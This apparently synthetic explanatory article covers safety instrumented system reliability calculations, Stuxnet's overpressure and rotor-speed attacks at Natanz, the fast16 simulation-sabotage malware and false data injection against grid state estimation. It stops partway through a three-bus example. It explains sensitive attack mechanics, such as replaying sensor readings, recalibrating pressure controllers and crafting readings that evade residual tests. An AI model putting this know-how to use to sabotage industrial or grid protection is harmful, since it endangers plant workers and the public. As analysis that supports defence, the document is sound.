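# Cyberattacks on industrial safety and protection systems, from Stuxnet to Triton

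## How industrial protection works and what its reliability figures assume

Industrial plants and electric power grids have protective systems that detect dangerous conditions and respond by shutting down a process or disconnecting a machine. In a refinery, sensors and valves cut off the fuel to an overheating furnace. In a power station, relays disconnect a generator whose current or frequency goes outside safe limits. Engineers designed this equipment to cope with worn parts, broken wires and accidental mistakes. From 2007 on, researchers and then attackers showed that a person with access to its computers could feed it false information, switch it off or use it to cause damage. The best-known cases are Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 after it had sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, and Triton, malware that intruders loaded into the safety controllers of a petrochemical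 plant in 2017.

Plant owners and regulators rely on protective systems partly because engineers can calculate how rarely these systems fail. The implications of the attacks for that figure depend on how engineers calculate it.

### Control and protection

A plant's normal control system runs continuously, measuring the process and adjusting valves and motors to keep temperatures, pressures and levels where the operators want them. A protective system almost never does anything visible. It acts only on a demand, which is an event in the plant that requires it to intervene, and then brings the equipment to a safe state, usually shut down or isolated.

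*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lectures on reliability engineering by Lundteigen and Rausand, illustrates the division between control and protection with a storage tank. The control system has a level sensor, a controller and a control valve that sets the rate of filling. If the control valve opens when it should not, the tank may overflow. A second set of equipment, with its own level sensor, controller and shutdown valve, guards against that. It is a safety instrumented system (SIS), a set of sensors, a controller and valves or switches that is separate from normal control and brings a plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed. The controller in an SIS is a computer called the safety controller.

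In a typical design, the level sensor's electrical signal rises with the liquid in the tank. The safety controller compares the signal with the limit stored in its program and, when the signal passes that limit, switches off the current to a small solenoid valve. The solenoid valve vents the compressed air that was holding the shutdown valve open, a spring closes the shutdown valve, and the flow into the tank stops. The shutdown valve should then stay closed until someone resets it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises against trips that reset themselves unless the designer can justify it.

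The spring makes this design fail-safe. The valve needs electricity and air to stay open, so a power cut or a severed cable also closes it, and the most common faults cause a needless shutdown rather than prevent a necessary one. Some hazards do not allow this design because the process is safe only if the protective system does something, such as injecting a chemical that stops a reaction or starting emergency cooling. HSE warns that such systems depend heavily on power and other utilities. Needless shutdowns also reduce production, and Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, lists avoiding them as one of the two main functions of an SIS, alongside acting when a demand occurs.

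Two other kinds of protective equipment appear in the history of these attacks. The first mainly protects machinery, like the system at Natanz that isolated failing centrifuges so the rest could keep running. The second is the protective relay, used on power grids, which monitors electrical quantities on a line or machine and opens or blocks circuit breakers when those quantities are abnormal. A relay usually needs battery power to open a breaker, so losing power does not by itself produce the safe state. Disconnecting too much can also black out customers.

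The reliability figures discussed below are for safety instrumented systems and come from two standards of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC's *Functional safety* (2016) presents IEC 61511 as its version for the process industries. Rausand describes IEC 61508 as applying to all safety-related systems that use electronics, whatever the sector, so its wording does not strictly exclude a relay or a machine-protection system on which people's safety depends. In practice, engineers specify grid relays under separate standards, and Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Concepts and Requirements* that the process industry uses a separate, similar scale for protecting assets. The arithmetic applies to Natanz or to a relay only by analogy.

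### Inside a safety controller

Controllers that must work when needed, without shutting the plant down over one faulty chip, often contain three computers. The security firm Midnight Blue describes this design in Triconex, the product line that Triton later targeted. Three main processors run the same program, each with its own clock, power regulation and circuitry. Every input and output module also has three separate channels, one per processor. At regular intervals, the processors compare their data and their copies of the program over a dedicated link. If their values for a signal differ, the controller uses the value that two of them share and corrects the third. It also distinguishes a single discrepancy from a repeated pattern.

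In two-out-of-three voting, which engineers also use for sensors, the system shuts the plant down when at least two of three channels detect a dangerous condition. If one channel fails to detect the danger, the other two can still trigger a shutdown, and a false alarm from one channel is not enough to cause one. A simpler scheme uses two channels, either of which can trigger the shutdown. It protects slightly better against missed detections but shuts the plant down whenever one channel raises a false alarm.

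Engineers write the controller's program on an engineering workstation, an ordinary computer with the manufacturer's software. The software translates the finished logic into machine code and sends it over a network link to the controller. The limits, the voting rules, the response to each alarm and every later change reach the controller this way. Since all three processors receive the same program, comparing copies can reveal that one has become corrupted, but not that the engineer typed the wrong limit, because all three copies would contain the same error.

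### Two classes of failure

The typing error and the corrupted copy are examples of two kinds of failure that IEC 61508 distinguishes throughout. Ladkin (2018) reproduces the definitions in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. A random hardware failure results from physical degradation. Across many components, such failures occur "at predictable rates but at unpredictable (i.e. random) times". A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a mistake in the specification, the software or the operating procedures. Repairing the broken unit usually does not remove the cause, because the replacement has the same flaw. Only a change to the design or the procedure does. A note to the definition adds that one can induce a systematic failure by simulating its cause.

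Every failure of a safety system belongs to one class or the other, and software does not wear out, so software failures are systematic.

Engineers also sort failures by consequence. A safe failure at worst causes a needless shutdown, while a dangerous one leaves the system unable to act. A dangerous failure matters much less if someone finds out about it quickly, so modern controllers test themselves continuously. Rausand distinguishes two kinds of test. One checks a circuit's voltages, currents and signal timing against expected values, and the other compares the data held by two or more units. The share of dangerous failures that these tests catch is called the diagnostic coverage.

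The rest stay hidden until a demand or a proof test reveals them. In a proof test, technicians periodically exercise the function to find hidden faults and restore the equipment. Hidden failures are so rare that a component's own history gives little evidence of its failure rate. For a component with two dangerous undetected failures per million hours and a yearly test, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that about 56 years pass before a test finds the first one. A site with 25 such components should expect to find one about every two years.

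### The calculation

The usual measure for a function that acts less than once a year is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that it fails to act when needed. Safety integrity levels (SILs) divide PFD into four bands. SIL 1 covers PFDs from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100, and each higher level lowers both limits tenfold, so SIL 3 means a PFD between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. According to Lundteigen and Rausand, SIL 3 is the highest level that process plants use for such functions. They give last-line duties, such as isolating an oil well, as examples.

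Start with one channel. Let λ be its rate of dangerous undetected failures and T the time between proof tests. If the rate is constant, the chance that the channel has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which for small values is very nearly λt. The chance climbs from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, and its average is half the final value:

PFD = λT/2

With a failure rate λ of one per million hours and a yearly test (T = 8,760 hours), λT is 0.00876. The PFD is half that, 0.0044 or about 1 in 230, which is in the SIL 2 band. The PFD is also the fraction of time during which the function has failed without anyone knowing, in this case about 38 hours a year.

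With three channels and two-out-of-three voting, protection is lost when two channels have failed. The chance that a given pair has failed by time t is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the test interval. There are three possible pairs, so the total is (λT)², or 0.000077. On that figure alone, the function would reach SIL 4.

It does not, because channels do not fail only one at a time. A batch of sensors may share a manufacturing flaw, the same corrosive vapour may reach all of them, or one technician may miscalibrate the set. A common-cause failure is one cause that disables several redundant channels at once, and β stands for its share of all failures. The standard model treats this share as if it were one extra component, with failure rate βλ, on which the whole arrangement depends:

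PFD = (λT)² + βλT/2

At β = 5% the second term is 0.00022 and the sum is about 0.0003, which is within SIL 3. Lundteigen and Rausand also reduce the first term slightly, because only a share 1 − β of failures is independent, but this barely changes the result.

Tripling the equipment has improved the figure about fifteenfold. Common causes account for roughly three quarters of the remaining probability of failure, and for about 87% at β = 10%, according to Lundteigen and Rausand. A designer can therefore improve the figure a good deal by lowering β but only a little by adding a fourth channel. Because the result depends so heavily on β, the value chosen for it deserves more suspicion than any other input.

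Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, checked the usual values against about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations, sorting the failures into independent and dependent ones. A standard Norwegian data handbook had given an assumed β of 5 to 7% for this equipment. Hauge and colleagues proposed values from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, with 15% for process sensors. The results varied a great deal between sites, and some equipment groups had no common-cause events on some installations, so no single value is firm. But the proposed value was higher than the handbook's in every group, and they concluded that earlier predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic.

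The basic formula overstates the reliability of three-channel systems in another way. It uses the same β whether the system needs one working channel or two, although two-out-of-three voting fails as soon as a common cause disables any two channels. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a worked example from an industry group, applies the correction in IEC 61508, which multiplies β by 1.5 for this arrangement. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* describes a Norwegian method that doubles the common-cause term instead. The table shows how much such choices change the example's result, with λ and T unchanged.

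| Arrangement | PFD | Band |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 | SIL 2 |
| Two-out-of-three, no common causes | 0.00008 | SIL 4 |
| Two-out-of-three, β = 5% | 0.0003 | SIL 3 |
| Two-out-of-three, β = 5% × 1.5 | 0.0004 | SIL 3 |
| Two-out-of-three, β = 15% | 0.0007 | SIL 3 |
| Two-out-of-three, β = 15% × 1.5 | 0.0011 | SIL 2 |

A complete function consists of sensors, a controller and valves in series. It fails if any of these three parts fails, so engineers add up their PFDs. The 61508 Association does this for a system that protects a pipeline or vessel from overpressure. The system has three pressure sensors, a redundant controller and two shutdown valves, either of which can stop the flow on its own. The total PFD is 0.00129. The valves contribute 0.00105 and the sensors 0.00024. The controller contributes 0.0000019, about 1/700 of the total.

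Diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that self-tests detect, explains the imbalance. With the example's failure rates, self-tests catch more than 99% of dangerous failures in the controller's central processor but only about 16% of those in a valve assembly. A valve that has stood open for a year may have seized, and no electronic check will reveal it. Safety engineers therefore have good reason to focus on valves, and based on these numbers the controller appears to need the least attention.

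### What the figure takes for granted

The calculation needs known failure rates. In the overpressure example, the rates for sensors and valves come from a Norwegian handbook of field data, and the rates for the controller's modules come from their certificates. Using either source means assuming that the plant's equipment will fail at the same rate as similar equipment has elsewhere. The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant over time, which fits electronics well but mechanical equipment less well, according to Control Global's *The ins and outs of safety integrity level reliability calculations*.

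It also assumes that each proof test returns the equipment to as-new condition, but real tests fall short of this. Technicians may close a valve and time it without checking for leaks, and in the 61508 Association's example that omission leaves 15% of valve failures undiscovered. Allowing for imperfect tests as well as the larger β raises the total PFD from 0.00129 to 0.00339. Some faults remain hidden however often the equipment is tested. Lundteigen and Rausand mention a fire detector installed in the wrong place, which can pass every test and still fail to detect a fire.

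The channels must fail mostly independently. The β term accounts for common-cause failures, but it works only if they are a modest and stable fraction of all failures. At β = 100% the voting would be worthless, because the common-cause term alone would equal the PFD of a single channel.

The assumption least visible in the formulas is that demands arrive independently of whether the protection is working. Engineers estimate how often an accident will happen by multiplying the frequency of demands by the PFD. If a tank's control system would overfill it once in ten years without protection, and the protection has a PFD of 0.0003, an overflow should occur about once in 33,000 years. This calculation is valid only if demands come at random moments, because the PFD is an average over time. If they cluster in periods when the protection is not working, the chance of failure is much higher than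 the PFD.

Suppose the tank's designer had saved money by having the control system and the safety system share one level sensor. If the sensor sticks at a low reading, the control system keeps filling the tank, and the safety controller gets the same reading and does not respond. The same fault creates the demand and disables the protection, so multiplying the two probabilities would be badly misleading. Lundteigen and Rausand therefore restrict the measure to functions that operate independently of the control system, and HSE asks designers to consider shared power, wiring routes, maintenance procedures and personnel as well as shared parts.

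### How the standards handle systematic failure

The λ values don't cover systematic failures, such as a wrong limit in the program or a flaw in the controller's software. According to the definition that Ladkin quotes, the events that lead to systematic failures are hard to predict, so nobody can assign these failures an accurate rate. According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, by the consultancy exida, the standards committee included only random failures in the calculation because it thought a design change could fix a systematic failure permanently.

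IEC 61508 leaves systematic failures out of the probability calculation but still sets requirements for them. A designer who claims SIL 3 must meet separate SIL 3 requirements for hardware, for software and for systematic failures generally. Only the hardware requirements include a PFD. For the others, the designer selects measures from checklists, guided by the required level. IEC's *Overview of techniques and measures* (2010), the seventh part of the standard, has one annex on controlling random hardware failures and another on avoiding systematic ones.

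The measures are mostly good engineering practice written down. They include formal or semi-formal specification, modular software, restricted programming languages, planned testing, competent staff, and controls on who may modify a running system. The standards apply them from the first hazard analysis to decommissioning, with audits along the way. Lundteigen and Rausand describe their purpose as making the effect of non-random failures negligible. An auditor can confirm that a team followed the procedures, but the procedures don't produce a measured rate that could show whether the remaining effect is negligible, and the PFD is the same whether they worked well or badly.

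## How Stuxnet fed false readings to a protection system

Engineers who calculate a probability of failure on demand assume that the values reaching the controller come from the sensors. Stuxnet made that assumption false at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Its earliest known version took over the controllers that protected the centrifuges and fed their program a recording of normal readings while using the protective valves to raise the gas pressure. Popular accounts often conflate this version with the later one, which became famous in 2010. The later version changed the centrifuges' speed instead and left the protection system alone.

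Most public knowledge of the earlier version comes from two analyses. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the security consultant Ralph Langner combined the attack code with details of the plant, many of which he read off control screens shown on Iranian television. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues analysed a copy of the code for the security company Symantec. Someone had submitted that version to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, and no antivirus company recognised it for more than five years.

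### Why Natanz needed a protection system

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas in a tall, thin rotor so that the slightly heavier molecules collect near the wall. One centrifuge separates very little, so plants pipe many together into a cascade. A cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges arranged in 15 stages. Gas entered at stage 10, enriched gas (the product) left at stage 1, and depleted gas (the tails) left at stage 15.

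The IR-1 centrifuge was an obsolete European design that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen, and Iran never got it to run reliably. Langner thinks Iran lowered the gas pressure to protect the rotors, which would explain why the machines did at best half the work they should have done. But Iran could build centrifuges faster than they broke, so it accepted the breakage and needed equipment that would keep a cascade running while machines in it failed.

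Each centrifuge therefore had a vibration sensor and three fast shut-off valves, one each on its feed, product and tails pipes. The valves had to be fast because a crashing rotor converts its kinetic energy into heat and sends a pulse of hot gas down the pipes, which can wreck neighbouring machines, according to *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank. When the vibration passed a limit, the system closed the three valves within milliseconds. Technicians could then replace the isolated machine while the rest of the cascade kept working.

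If these isolation valves shut off several failed machines in one stage before anyone replaced them, the gas had fewer machines to flow through and the pressure in the stage rose. Centrifuges run close to vacuum and tolerate very little extra pressure. A slight rise reduces efficiency, a larger one puts more stress on the rotor, and at high enough pressure the gas turns solid. Iran therefore fitted every stage with an exhaust valve leading to a dump system, which plants normally use only to empty a cascade in an emergency. A small dedicated pressure controller opened the valve when the stage's pressure exceeded a setpoint and closed it once the pressure had fallen.

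The isolation valves, the exhaust valves and their sensors made up the Cascade Protection System. It used Siemens S7-417 controllers, a high-end model for general industrial use, and each controller served up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. The attack code contains routines for the redundant version of this model, in which a second controller takes over if the first fails, so Langner thinks Iran used that version. The second controller does not help if both run the same malicious program.

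### The overpressure attack

The malware reached the controllers through the engineering workstation. It travelled inside project files for Step 7, the Siemens software for programming these controllers, and infected any computer on which an engineer opened one. Langner believes contractors unknowingly carried it into the plant. Once on the workstation, it replaced the software library that Step 7 uses to communicate with controllers, which let it add its own code to theirs.

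Stuxnet first checked that it had found the right plant. Engineers label every valve and sensor in a project, and the malware read those labels for signs of the Natanz layout, including the number of centrifuges in each of the 15 stages. McDonald and colleagues found that it then scored the 18 cascades in a module and selected the six with the highest scores.

The operating system of the S7-417 controller normally copies sensor readings into an area of memory called the process image. The control program reads its inputs from there and writes its commands to a matching output area, and the operating system passes those commands on to the valves. Stuxnet switched off this automatic copying and did the copying itself. At first it passed everything on unchanged, so the plant ran as before, and a test of the protective valves in this period should have shown that they worked.

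The code then waited, for about a month according to McDonald and colleagues, until the plant was running steadily. Among other conditions, at least one cascade had to have operated for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297, and the auxiliary valves had to have stayed still for 300 successive readings. Then the attack began:

1. The code recorded the controller's inputs for 21 seconds, one snapshot per second.
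2. It wrote this recording into the process image over and over. The legitimate program kept running and responded correctly to the false values, but its commands no longer reached the valves. The control-room screens and the software alarms took their values from the same place, so they also indicated normal operation. According to Symantec, the code also blocked any attempt by an operator to change the valve settings.
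3. It closed the isolation valves of 110 of the 164 centrifuges. No gas could leave through the end stages, but it continued to enter at stage 10, where every machine stayed open.
4. It kept the exhaust valves shut, so the rising pressure had no outlet.

The counts by McDonald and colleagues show how the closures were distributed. Within a stage, the code picked its starting point at random.

| Stages | Centrifuges | Isolated |
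|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (product end) | 4 | 4 |
| 3–9 | 76 | 57 |
| 10 (feed) | 24 | 0 |
| 11–13 | 48 | 37 |
| 14–15 (tails end) | 12 | 12 |
| Whole cascade | 164 | 110 |

The fourth step was the hardest, because the replayed readings had no effect on the exhaust valves. The pressure controllers received their signals directly from the sensors, so they would have detected the real pressure and opened the valves. Langner tentatively suggests that Stuxnet changed the pressure controllers' calibration. A pressure sensor's electrical signal is not exactly proportional to pressure, so the pressure controller uses a stored correction to convert the signal into a true value. The S7-417 had a data link to the pressure controllers, which the malware could use to overwrite the correction so that every signal, however high, converted to a normal pressure. The valve would then never open, even though the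 sensor, pressure controller and valve were all in working order. The malware also had to recalibrate six more pressure controllers, at the points where gas entered and left the cascade, because they would otherwise have raised an alarm and shut off the feed.

The result resembles the storage tank whose control and safety systems share one level sensor. At Natanz, the same code created the demand on the protection system, by closing the isolation valves, and disabled the response. The pressure controllers were physically separate from the S7-417, so they would have counted as independent in an analysis of hardware failures, but the data link between them was enough to defeat that independence.

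### How the attack ended

Langner and Symantec agree on most of this sequence but differ on how it ended. Langner infers that the code monitored the centrifuges, most likely through their vibration sensors, and stopped before large numbers of them broke. The stopping conditions that McDonald and colleagues at Symantec found in the code involve pressure, valve positions and elapsed time, but not vibration. The build-up ended when the pressure near the feed stage exceeded five times its expected value, or after at most about two hours. The code then opened nearly all of a group of 25 "auxiliary" valves, kept blocking changes for about seven more minutes, and returned to waiting for its next opportunity.

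Researchers also disagree about the purpose of the auxiliary valves. McDonald and colleagues thought they controlled the flow into and out of stages. Langner's firm, the Langner Group, replied that the first fifteen are the exhaust valves, and pointed to a control-room screen that shows them leading to a separate collecting pipe. The Institute for Science and International Security also thinks that most of the 25 valves belong to the dump line. If so, the last step of the attack vented the gas that the protection system would have vented much earlier.

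The fivefold limit is relevant to how much damage the attackers wanted. The institute estimates that the normal pressure at the rotor wall is 20 to 30 torr (1 torr is about 1.3 millibar) and that the gas turns solid at about 130 torr. Five times the normal pressure is 100 to 150 torr, which is around that point. Solid material can destroy a centrifuge by unbalancing the spinning rotor or overloading its wall. Langner argues that the attackers wanted to keep the gas from solidifying, since that could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once and exposed the operation. In his view, they aimed to strain the rotors so that they would break prematurely, perhaps weeks after an attack. The institute's estimates suggest a narrower margin than his account requires. By its estimate, one attack could have destroyed up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade, or all 54 that were still open if the feed stage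 failed too. It adds that gas trapped in the other 110 might have overheated and damaged them.

### The rotor-speed attack

The next version researchers recovered has a compilation date of June 2009. It spread by itself, using previously unknown flaws in Windows and stolen digital certificates, and this conspicuous behaviour led to its discovery in 2010. At Natanz it targeted the Centrifuge Drive System, which sets the speed of the rotors. A smaller Siemens controller, the S7-315, managed the drives of each cascade through frequency converters, which are power supplies that set a motor's speed.

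The IR-1's normal speed is about 63,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). In a 15-minute attack, the malware sent commands to raise it to 84,600 rpm. About 27 days later, it sent commands to slow the rotors to 120 rpm and then return them to normal speed, which took 50 minutes in all. The cycle started again after another 27 days. Overspeeding presses the gas harder against the rotor wall and stretches the metal. Slowing down is also dangerous because the IR-1 runs above several critical speeds at which it vibrates strongly, and a rotor may break each time it passes through one.

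The code commanded these speeds, but the rotors may not have reached them. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, an earlier report from the same institute, calculated the likely acceleration from the malware's settings for one make of converter, which the malware set to speed up by 0.35 revolutions per second every second. Over 15 minutes this adds about 19,000 rpm, for a top speed of roughly 79,000 to 83,000 rpm depending on the starting point. That is slightly below the speed at which the aluminium rotor must burst, but it may be high enough to break the rotor through resonance. In the slowing attack, the rotors may have lost less than 12,000 rpm before the time ran out. Langner thinks that staff without ear protection would have heard the change, but he assumes that the rotors nearly stopped, and a smaller drop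 would have been harder to notice.

Stuxnet replayed recorded readings to the operators only in its overpressure attack. Many descriptions say it also did so while it spun the centrifuges to destruction, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about the malware. He adds that the recording method would not even have worked on the smaller controller. In the speed attack, the malicious code sat at the beginning of the controller's program, which runs in a continuous loop, and ended each pass before the legitimate code could run. Any display of rotor speed relied on values in memory that the legitimate code was supposed to update, so during the attack those values stayed as they had been before it. Because rotor speed is constant in normal operation, the old values looked correct. According to Albright and colleagues, the malicious code also switched off the converters' own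 warnings.

The speed attack did not interfere with the Cascade Protection System. The file still contained most of the code for the overpressure attack, but the malware no longer ran it. Langner found nothing in the code to coordinate the two attacks, though he had at first suspected that one disabled the protection while the other broke the rotors. When a rotor cracked, the isolation valves could still cut off the centrifuge and the exhaust valves could still relieve the pressure. If a whole stage failed, the system could dump the gas from the entire cascade. Symantec told Albright and colleagues that it had found no code to prevent such a dump. The protection system may therefore have saved some centrifuges, though nobody has been able to say how many.

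### How many centrifuges broke

Nobody outside the operation knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected. The evidence on losses comes from inspectors for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who regularly recorded how many cascades at Natanz were installed and how many were enriching uranium. Albright and colleagues compared successive IAEA reports and found a disturbance in one section of the plant, module A26. The number of its 18 cascades that were enriching fell from 12 in June 2009 to ten in August and six in November, even as the number of centrifuges installed across the plant rose to a peak of 8,692. The February 2010 report showed that 11 of the module's cascades, with 1,804 centrifuges, were disconnected.

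From this they concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Some breakage was normal, and officials close to the IAEA had estimated it at up to 10% a year, or about 870 machines for the plant at its peak size. Losing 1,000 within a few months is well above that rate, but sabotage is not the only possible explanation.

The code supports the link with Stuxnet. It returns the motors to 1,064 hertz, the same figure that a government official had given the institute for the IR-1 in 2008. Iran also admitted that it had been attacked. President Ahmadinejad said in November 2010 that software had caused "problems for a limited number of our centrifuges", while Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of the country's atomic energy organisation, insisted that his staff had caught the malware before it did harm.

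Albright and colleagues also gave reasons for doubt. A batch of badly made parts could have caused the failures in A26, although this would not explain why the machines ran for so long before failing. They could not confirm that Natanz used the makes of frequency converter that the malware looked for. A24, the oldest module, showed no obvious widespread damage. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the months when the losses occurred, though it stayed far below what the machines were designed to produce.

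Later assessments vary in confidence. At the end of 2010 The Langner Group expected the next inspection to show far more than 984 damaged machines. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reported that the institute, in an update, called the effect significant but found that Iran had continued to stockpile enriched uranium. By 2013 Langner considered the outcome unclear, and wrote that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had an entirely different cause. The plant's troubles also continued after Stuxnet became public. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, found that output had grown to about 150 kg a month in the year to October 2011, but that this took a disproportionate number of additional centrifuges. The widely repeated figure of 1,000 is an estimate of how many machines Iran replaced, and no one has traced the individual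 failures to the malware.

The evidence for the overpressure attack is even thinner. The institute noted that up to 20% of centrifuges crashed when the plant first started up, close to the 18% loss per cascade it had calculated for the attack. It also found that the plant used more gas than its output justified during most of 2007 and again from late 2008, and that output per centrifuge fell sharply around the end of 2008. It called its conclusion preliminary because inexperienced operators could have produced the same pattern. Any change to the number of centrifuges or stages in a cascade would have made the attack useless, according to Langner, and Iran made such changes over time.

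### Damage that looked like unreliability

Langner argues that the attackers wanted to shorten the life of Iran's centrifuges and make its engineers doubt their own competence, not to cause a spectacular failure. In the summer of 2010 Iran was operating about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock, so he reasons that destroying every running machine would have delayed the programme by no more than the two years he attributes to Stuxnet anyway. A sudden mass failure would also have prompted an investigation, which the attackers might avoid by causing more breakage in a plant that already suffered a great deal of it.

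He also says the overpressure attack was so intricate that the attackers must have tested it on a working cascade filled with real uranium hexafluoride, and he estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into concealment. Attackers who did not mind being noticed could have avoided that expense.

The argument that the attackers wanted to avoid suspicion is strong for the overpressure attack. It would explain why they replayed the readings, limited the duration and chose only six of 18 cascades, and the institute separately suggested this reason for the choice of six. The argument is weaker for the speed attack. The attackers left the Cascade Protection System running, although a small piece of existing code could have disabled it, and Langner takes this as further evidence that they did not want a catastrophe. But they also commanded a speed close to the rotor's bursting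 point, and Langner found that they had become much less careful about detection. The code cannot show why the attackers changed their method. McDonald and colleagues read the change as a sign that the overpressure attack had not fully met its makers' goals. The institute concluded more specifically that the attackers wanted to destroy more centrifuges than the overpressure attack could. Langner instead suspects that new people took over the operation and wanted to find out what such weapons could do.

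Whatever the intention, the disguise would have affected reliability records. A technician who found a cracked rotor at Natanz had good reason to log it as another random hardware failure. Anyone who later used that log to estimate the IR-1's failure rate would have included the sabotage.

### Sabotage code from 2005

SentinelLABS's *fast16* (April 2026), from the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes older Windows malware that also worked by giving engineers false numbers. The malware's main components carry compilation dates of July and August 2005. It altered other programs in memory as the computer loaded them. Most of its 101 rules changed the order in which a program's instructions ran, but one inserted a mathematical routine that subtly changed the results of high-precision calculations. SentinelLABS searched a large collection of software from the period and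 found fewer than ten files that matched two or more of the rules. The closest matches included LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions, as well as packages for structural engineering and for modelling water flow.

The malware also spread to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on a second machine as a check might have got the same wrong answer. In the terms of the reliability standards, this is a deliberate common-cause failure. However, Fast16 did not attack a protection system, and as of its May 2026 update, SentinelLABS had not identified all of the malware's target programs or any resulting damage. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis, examined the routine that tampers with simulations and accepted that it is real.

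The origin of fast16 and its age relative to Stuxnet are less certain. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, wrote that it was probably American and that its makers deployed it against Iran. SentinelLABS named neither a culprit nor a victim, but noted that the name "fast16" appears in a leaked list that the US National Security Agency used to recognise other states' or friendly malware, and that public reports connect LS-DYNA with Iranian weapons research. It also claimed that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet. Antiy CERT's *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, a response from a Chinese security firm that regards SentinelLABS's publication as American propaganda, rejects this claim for dating Stuxnet from 2010. Antiy has a point about the dates, because Stuxnet's makers registered a control server for the overpressure version on 3 November 2005, less than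 four months after the compilation date of fast16's sabotage component. Compilation dates can also mislead, and McDonald and colleagues found those in the early version of Stuxnet unreliable. The two projects may well have been under way at the same time.

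## False measurements that pass the power grid's error checks

Stuxnet could play recorded readings to the controllers at Natanz because it controlled every reading that reached them. An attacker rarely has that much control over a power grid's readings, which reach the control centre from hundreds or thousands of meters in substations spread over a wide area. The physics of the network ties these readings together, so a false one usually contradicts those from nearby meters. Control centres use such contradictions to find broken meters. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that an attacker who knows the grid's layout can alter several readings together so that no contradiction appears.

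### What operators use the estimate for

Engineers describe a grid as a set of buses joined by lines. A bus is a point, usually inside a substation, where lines, generators and customers' loads connect. The alternating voltage at each bus has a magnitude and an angle, which is how far its wave is ahead of or behind the wave at a chosen reference bus. The magnitudes and angles determine the power flow on every line, so engineers call them the state of the grid.

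Conventional meters measure the power flowing along lines and the power entering or leaving the grid at each bus, but not the voltage angles. Their readings always contain a small error, and sometimes a large one when a meter breaks. State estimation computes the most likely voltages and angles from these redundant measurements.

*N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a modern control centre uses its estimate of the grid's state. Software calculates the load at each bus from the estimate. A contingency analysis then simulates the loss of each line or generator in turn and lists the lines that would approach or exceed their limits. A dispatch program then chooses the cheapest combination of generator outputs that keeps the lines within those limits. A wrong estimate can therefore lead to wrong instructions to power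 stations, even if the attacker never touches a generator or a circuit breaker.

Protective relays act on their own local measurements without waiting for this estimate. State estimation helps operators avoid grid conditions that would trigger the relays.

### The estimate and the residual test

Let z be the list of m readings and x the list of n unknown state variables. The simplest model connecting them is linear:

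z = Hx + e

Here e is the meters' random errors, and H is an m-by-n matrix. Each entry gives the change in one reading when one state variable changes by one unit. H depends on which lines are in service and on their electrical properties. Engineers call this the DC model, although the grid carries alternating current. It assumes that all voltage magnitudes are fixed, so only the angles are unknown, and that the flow on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends.

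Since there are more readings than unknowns and every reading contains some error, no x fits them all exactly. The usual method, weighted least squares, picks the x that minimises the sum of the squared mismatches, after dividing each by the variance of that meter's error so that accurate meters count for more. If W is the diagonal matrix of these weights, the estimate is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the actual readings and those calculated from the estimate. Bad-data detection raises an alarm when the size of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ. If the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, the weighted sum of squared residuals follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so engineers can set the threshold to give a chosen rate of false alarms. Another common version of the test divides each residual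 by its expected spread, discards the reading with the largest scaled residual, and repeats the estimate.

Like two-out-of-three voting, this test relies on errors being independent. Power engineers knew in the 1980s that several related errors could mislead it, for example by making a good meter look like the worst one, and they developed methods to identify such groups of errors. But Liu and colleagues point out that all of these methods still used the residual to decide whether there was bad data to look for.

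Suppose an attacker adds an error a to the readings, and chooses it so that a = Hc for some list c of changes to the state. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because the matrices in front of c cancel. The new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate has moved by exactly c and the residual has not changed. If the original readings passed the test, so do the false ones. Liu and colleagues call this false data injection. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the false readings add nothing to the residual. They are the readings the meters would have given, errors included, if the grid had been in the state x + c.

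### An example with three buses

In a simple example with three buses, a line joins each pair. Bus 1 is the reference, so its angle is zero, and the unknowns are the angles at buses 2 and 3. Each line has a susceptance of 1, so the flow from one bus to another equals the first bus's angle minus the second's. Each line has one meter. The rows of H for lines 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 are (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1).

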